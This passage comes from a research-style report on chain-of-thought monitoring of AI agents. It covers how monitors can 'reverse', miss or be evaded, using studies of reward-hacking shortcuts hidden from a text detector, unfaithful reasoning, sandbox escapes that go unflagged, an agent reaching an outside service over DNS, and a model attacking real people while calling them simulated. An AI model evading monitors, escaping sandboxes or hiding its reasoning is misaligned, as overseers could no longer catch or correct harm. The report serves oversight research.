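### Activations and code as a second channel

A second channel can help when the agent's reasoning no longer shows what influenced its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) measured this in *Catching rationalization in the act* by giving three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. In "motivated" cases the model switched to the hinted option, while in "aligned" cases it would have chosen that option anyway. The final answer is the hinted option in both, so a monitor has to find evidence of the hint's influence elsewhere.

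One monitor, GPT-5-nano, read the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer, and was told how the hint worked. The other was a probe on the model's activations. For two of the three kinds of hint, the researchers excluded responses whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert", which left the text monitor with the harder cases.

Probes that read the activations at the end of the reasoning had higher AUROCs than the text monitor, by a large margin for Qwen and Gemma models and a smaller one for Llama. Probes that read the activations before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as the text monitor with the whole trace. When those early probes also had to rule out cases where the model would resist the hint, their AUROCs were between 0.65 and 0.82.

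The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because Mirtaheri and Belkin used labelled examples to fit a separate probe for each model, dataset and kind of hint, while GPT-5-nano had no such training. They did not test the two channels together, or test a frozen probe after the agent changed. Their result supports adding activations to monitoring where the written reasoning gives no evidence, but an operator would still need labels for each new setting.

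A probe's accuracy also depends on when it reads the activations. For Qwen on one set of questions, a probe identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95% at the end. In the middle, its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing.

In *HACKTRACE*, an activation monitor kept working after a text detector reversed. Jiang and colleagues used a classifier that counted words in the agent's code as a training penalty. The classifier's AUROC on the agent's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, a much larger drop than under other training penalties. The agent had largely stopped writing comments in its shortcuts, and 339 of 344 shortcuts scored below 0.5. The activation monitor, which was not used in the training, flagged 96% of them. The text detector's reversal is clear, although it read code rather than a chain of thought.

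Flipping the classifier would give an AUROC of 0.86 on those solutions, but the activation monitor needed no flip. The second channel can also be a classifier of the code's structure and literal values. When the researchers penalised the agent using that classifier instead, it kept an AUROC of 0.98 over the same length of training.

Combining the channels worked best. An activation monitor alone had an AUROC of 0.987 and the code features alone had 0.985, while a sum that included both reached 0.997. The combined monitor caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false positive rate, but if only 1% of runs involved shortcuts, half of its alarms would be false. On a different coding test, one activation monitor scored 0.917, while another that had done better in the original setting scored 0.634.

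A reversed monitor's scores should not be added unchanged to those of another monitor. Suppose a second monitor has an AUROC of 0.76, and an operator adds its standardised scores to those of the reversed monitor from the worked example, which has an AUROC of 0.41. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the sum has an AUROC of only 0.63, so using the second monitor alone would be better.

### Checking what the agent did

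An independent behavioural check does not rely on the changed text. Held-out tests separated Zhou and Tao's runs when the monitor's scores could not. But such tests can miss shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues found 150 runs in which the agent had taken a shortcut and still passed the held-out tests, usually by adding special cases for the visible inputs to a program that also solved the held-out ones. Many kinds of misbehaviour, such as misleading a user, have no test suite.

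An operator who can't check every transcript may want to check only the flagged ones. With a reversed monitor, this is worse than choosing at random. Among 10,000 transcripts with 1% misbehaviour, the unflipped monitor with a TPR of 0.04 and an FPR of 0.30 would flag 2,974, of which only 4 would involve misbehaviour. A random sample of the same size would contain about 30. Checking some randomly chosen transcripts, flagged or not, also gives the operator the labels needed to notice the reversal.

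## What reversal means for claims about chain-of-thought monitoring

Developers who rely on chain-of-thought monitoring usually reason that if a monitor has read an agent's reasoning and raised no alarm, the agent is probably behaving well. This inference rests on four premises:

1. An agent needs written reasoning to carry out serious misbehaviour.
2. The reasoning reveals the misbehaviour.
3. A monitor can recognise it in the text.
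4. The relation between scores and behaviour that developers measured in tests also holds in use.

Most of the missed detections and collapses described so far happened because the agent left something out or because the monitor didn't recognise what was there. These are different problems, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that each needs its own test.

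Reversal bears mainly on the last premise. Nobody would knowingly deploy a monitor that ranked misbehaviour below honest work in testing, so a reversed monitor in use almost always ranked cases correctly when its developers measured it. A ranking far below chance also requires text that still distinguishes honest agents from misbehaving ones, even though the differences no longer mean what they meant in the test. Reversal can also come from how the monitor reads the text, if its instructions describe the wrong cue, as they may have done for GLM-5.1's harmless directives.

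### What a silent monitor is evidence of

A monitor is silent when it reads a transcript and doesn't flag it. This happens with probability 1 − TPR if the transcript contains misbehaviour and 1 − FPR if it is honest. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio of silence:

LR = (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

When a monitor does not flag a case, the odds of misbehaviour after the check equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is the probability of no flag given misbehaviour, divided by the probability of no flag given honest behaviour. The absence of a flag is evidence of good conduct only if the ratio is below 1, which requires the monitor to flag a larger share of misbehaving cases than of honest ones. At chance the ratio is 1, and the absence of a flag gives no evidence either way. Under reversal the ratio exceeds 1, so the absence of a flag is evidence of misbehaviour.

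The table applies the formula to monitors from earlier examples, assuming that 1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour.

| Monitor | Misbehaving flagged | Honest flagged | LR of silence | Chance of misbehaviour after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 75% | 9% | 0.27 | 0.28% |
| Misses most cases | 18% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.86% |
| Collapsed | 9% | 9% | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| Slightly reversed | 5% | 9% | 1.04 | 1.04% |
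| Reversed, with many false alarms | 4% | 30% | 1.37 | 1.37% |

An operator who still believed the first row after a slight reversal would put the risk at 0.28% when it was 1.04%, almost four times as high. Nearly all of that error would also occur under a collapse. The likelihood ratio for silence can't exceed 1/(1 − FPR), so when false alarms are rare, silence from a reversed monitor is only very weak evidence of misbehaviour. The main harm is that the operator still treats silence as reassuring when it no longer is.

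The difference between collapse and reversal matters more if the operator uses the scores themselves. Suppose the operator clears any transcript that scores under 20. In the original worked example, with averages of 70 and 40, about 9% of honest transcripts score that low and only 0.04% of misbehaving ones do, a likelihood ratio of about 1/200. After the misbehaving average drops to 35, 16% of misbehaving transcripts score under 20 and the ratio rises to 1.7, so the lowest scores are now the strongest evidence of misbehavior.

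Errors also compound over a long record without flags, which safety cases tend to cite. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model cheats in every run or in none, and the monitor has flagged none of ten runs. If the monitor's errors are independent, this result from the working monitor favours honesty by about 400,000 to 1. The same result from the monitor in the last row favours cheating by about 24 to 1. Both ratios are exaggerated because runs of one model share writing habits, but a developer who assumes the wrong error rates could still be very confident and wrong.

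Training a model against a monitor is one way that a lack of flags can become weak evidence of good behavior. For example, Zhou and Tao's models reached the same median score with very different amounts of hacking.

### Reasoning that the task requires

The case for trusting a model's chain of thought is strongest on tasks the model can't do without it. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that on sufficiently hard tasks a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, which exposes at least part of its thinking to a reader. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues based *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) on the same distinction. They argued that earlier failures came from tasks the model could answer without reasoning, so the text could be a justification written after the fact. They measured perfect or nearly perfect monitorability when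 the reasoning was necessary.

Tests of frontier models also give monitoring some support. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's evaluation suite, found that most of them were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning it wrote in reply improved the results. In the experiment with hidden directives, the harmful directives stayed detectable in all eight models.

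Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers and that recent real incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs. In one, an OpenAI agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began a review three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that.

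Known incidents are a biased sample because incidents that leave no evidence are less likely to be discovered. They show that monitors catch some real misbehaviour, but we can't calculate a detection rate from them. Rein warns that logs help only if the agent can't tamper with them, and recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted.

Reasoning that an agent has to write out in order to misbehave gives some protection against reversal in particular. In the earlier example of a good monitor with a 10% false positive rate, the flag did worse than chance only after about 91% of misbehaving transcripts had lost their cues. If the agent has to work out even a tenth of its misbehaviour in writing, the flag stays above chance. Staying above chance is a low bar, since at a tenth the monitor would still miss 89% of the misbehaviour.

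Even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the text may not reveal what the answer depends on. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records with 22 attributes and had it choose among ten thyroid conditions. They removed one attribute at a time and, as in the intervention evaluations described earlier, used the drop in correct diagnoses to estimate the minimum share of correct answers that depended on that attribute.

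To ensure the reasoning was necessary, the researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it. They also required the attribute to raise the rate of correct answers by more than eight percentage points. Another language model then judged whether each chain of thought used the attribute or only repeated it from the record. Its judgments matched human labels 93% to 95% of the time.

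In the cases that qualified, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. Both influences were almost always missing from the reasoning.

These are omissions rather than reversals. Bürger and colleagues report no true negative rate because their method can't establish that an attribute had no influence on a particular answer. The near-total omission also limits how large a reversal could be. If the reasoning hardly ever describes the patient's sex as influential in any correct answer, a monitor looking for such statements would flag almost nothing in either group, and the AUROC of its flag would be close to 0.5.

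A model may need written reasoning to reach an answer but not to take a particular attribute into account. For example, it may need to write out the conversion of laboratory values, then account for the patient's sex in a single unwritten step. The researchers tested for this by adding the attribute only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so the model mostly could not apply the influence separately from the reasoning it needed for the answer. It is still unclear whether the attribute slightly influenced many steps or entered at a few isolated ones.

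They expect reasoning to become monitorable when a behaviour takes many consecutive steps devoted mainly to it, as long as the text is readable and training hasn't pushed the model to hide those steps. That hypothesis would fit their results and those of Emmons and colleagues. An agent planning an elaborate sabotage might need such steps, while one that leans towards a wrong answer might not. The experiments used harmless influences and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so they don't show which kinds of serious misbehaviour would need these steps.

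Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had anticipated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes. Models may no longer need a chain of thought for misbehaviour that takes a comparable amount of reasoning.

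### How developers report monitorability

Developers publish most of their evidence about monitoring in system cards, the documents released with a model that describe its tests. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compare what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026.

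OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all acknowledge some difficulty with chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", although it found the reasoning legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Claude Mythos Preview under the most effective prompt.

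Davies and Bearman recommend an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on.

| Indicator | What developers would disclose | Current disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial at all three |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | Partial at all three |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the text reflects the computation | Partial at all three |
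| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitoring system | Partial at all three |
| Uplift | How much reading the reasoning improves on reading actions alone | Full at all three |

The detection indicator could not reveal a reversal by itself. The share of harmful behaviour that evades a monitor is 1 − TPR, which is only the numerator of the likelihood ratio of silence. The denominator is the share of honest runs that the monitor doesn't flag. If 30% of harmful behaviour evades the monitor and it flags 5% of honest runs, the ratio is 0.32 and silence is reassuring. If it flags 80% of honest runs, the ratio is 1.5 and the flag is reversed. Few developers would tolerate 80%, but a reader of the disclosure can't rule it out without the false positive rate.

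The uplift indicator is more useful here. Davies and Bearman want developers to measure monitors that read only actions, only reasoning, or everything, to report each threat scenario separately, and to include at least one scenario with biased reasoning. If the monitor that read everything did worse than the one that read only actions, a reader would know that reading the reasoning had made it less accurate in that scenario. An average over all scenarios could hide this.

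The three companies use different tasks, measures and conditions, so their figures are hard to compare. Most also come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat. Davies and Bearman therefore suggest that assessors working inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, repeat the comparison with better access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that such assessors test how reliably monitors catch deception in the reasoning, and lists sampling flagged runs as a possible task. To find a reversal, they would also have to sample runs that the monitor passed, because most of the misbehaviour would be there.

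Other proposals address whether models need to write out their reasoning at all. Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research want developers to report "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. A low value would support the premise that serious misbehaviour needs written reasoning, but would give no evidence about whether a monitor ranks the resulting text correctly.

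Disclosure doesn't stop a company from releasing a model that is harder to monitor. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report monitorability. OpenAI reported the decline in Astra's monitorability but released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational damage may be too weak an incentive for companies to preserve monitorability.

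### Whether a test result carries over to deployment

A monitor's error rates come from tests, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

This matters for monitoring only if agents suspect a test less often in deployment, or for different reasons, and if the suspicion changes what they do or write. Nobody can tell how far testing and deployment differ in this respect without a deployment figure to compare with the 96%.

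If suspicion changes only how often the agent misbehaves, the monitor's error rates can stay the same while misbehaviour becomes more common among the runs it doesn't flag. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 1% of test runs and 5% of real ones. With the working monitor in the first table, the chance that an unflagged run contains misbehaviour rises from 0.28% in testing to 1.4% in real use.

If agents write differently when they suspect a test, error rates measured in tests may not carry over to deployment. A reversal would again require the change to differ between misbehaving and honest agents, for example if misbehaving agents became discreet in deployment while honest ones kept discussing the rules. But the change could also help the monitor. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. If agents are guarded in tests and open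 in deployment, monitors will do better in deployment than the tests suggest.

Existing results barely narrow this down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in what direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

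An evaluator can't solve the problem by looking only at runs in which the model had no suspicion. If the model is suspicious in 96% of runs, only about 40 of 1,000 test runs would be free of suspicion. If a tenth of those involved misbehaviour, the evaluator would have four misbehaving transcripts, too few to tell a good ranking from a reversed one.

A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also mislead a monitor. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt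 real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

A monitor that accepted the justification would score a real attack as a harmless exercise. If it also gave higher suspicion scores to agents that wrote at length about possible harm to real people, an honest agent that stopped because of that possibility would score higher than the attacker, reversing the ranking. Järviniemi and colleagues don't report testing this, but an evaluator could do so by comparing attacks that contain the justification with honest runs that raise the same question and stop.

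Monitors that ignore a model's reasoning can't be persuaded by it, but they can still miss escapes. In another UK AISI experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer one code-named DERWENT. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs.

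We can't tell from missed detections alone whether the monitor ranked escapes below ordinary work. We would also need to know what share of honest runs set off the alarm. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

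### What a sound claim reports

A claim such as "our monitor catches 90% of sabotage" omits most of what a reader needs to trust the monitor when it flags nothing. The claim should specify the versions of the agent and the monitor, the behaviour, and the channel the monitor read. It should also give an AUROC with a confidence interval for each condition, because an average can hide a reversal in one of them. The conditions should include those the agent will encounter in use, such as an instruction to be brief, a summary in place of the raw reasoning, and prompts that make a test more or less obvious. With 300 misbehaving and 300 honest runs in a condition, an AUROC of 0.90 has an interval of about 0.87 to 0.93.

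The claim also needs a false positive rate on honest runs by the same agent on the same tasks. In some of these runs, the agent should discuss a forbidden shortcut and reject it, because such runs are the most likely to score higher than misbehaving ones. Without honest runs, a monitor could appear perfect by flagging everything. Bürger and colleagues note that a model could similarly get a perfect score on their measure by describing every attribute as influential.

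A monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate together give the likelihood ratio of silence, which a developer should state with its uncertainty. If a monitor catches all of 20 misbehaving runs, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, and if it catches all of 100, as high as 3%. With few false alarms, the likelihood ratio of silence could then be as high as about 0.14 or 0.03, so neither result would justify treating a monitor's silence as proof that a run contained no misbehavior.

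Claims about chain-of-thought monitoring should also include the number of missing scores, counted separately for honest and misbehaving runs, and what the deployed system does when the monitor refuses or fails to answer. They should count runs that no monitor reads in the same way. A monitor that isn't running raises no alarm whether the run is honest or misbehaving, so the absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1. OpenAI believes that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but it wasn't running at the time.

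The figures apply only to the agent the developer tested. Further training can change how an agent writes even when no grader reads its reasoning. The developer should therefore rerun the frozen monitor on the new version, with fresh labels from an independent behavioural check, and publish the results beside the old ones. If the developer has since adjusted the monitor, the frozen version's results are still worth reporting because they show what would have happened to an operator who hadn't noticed the change.
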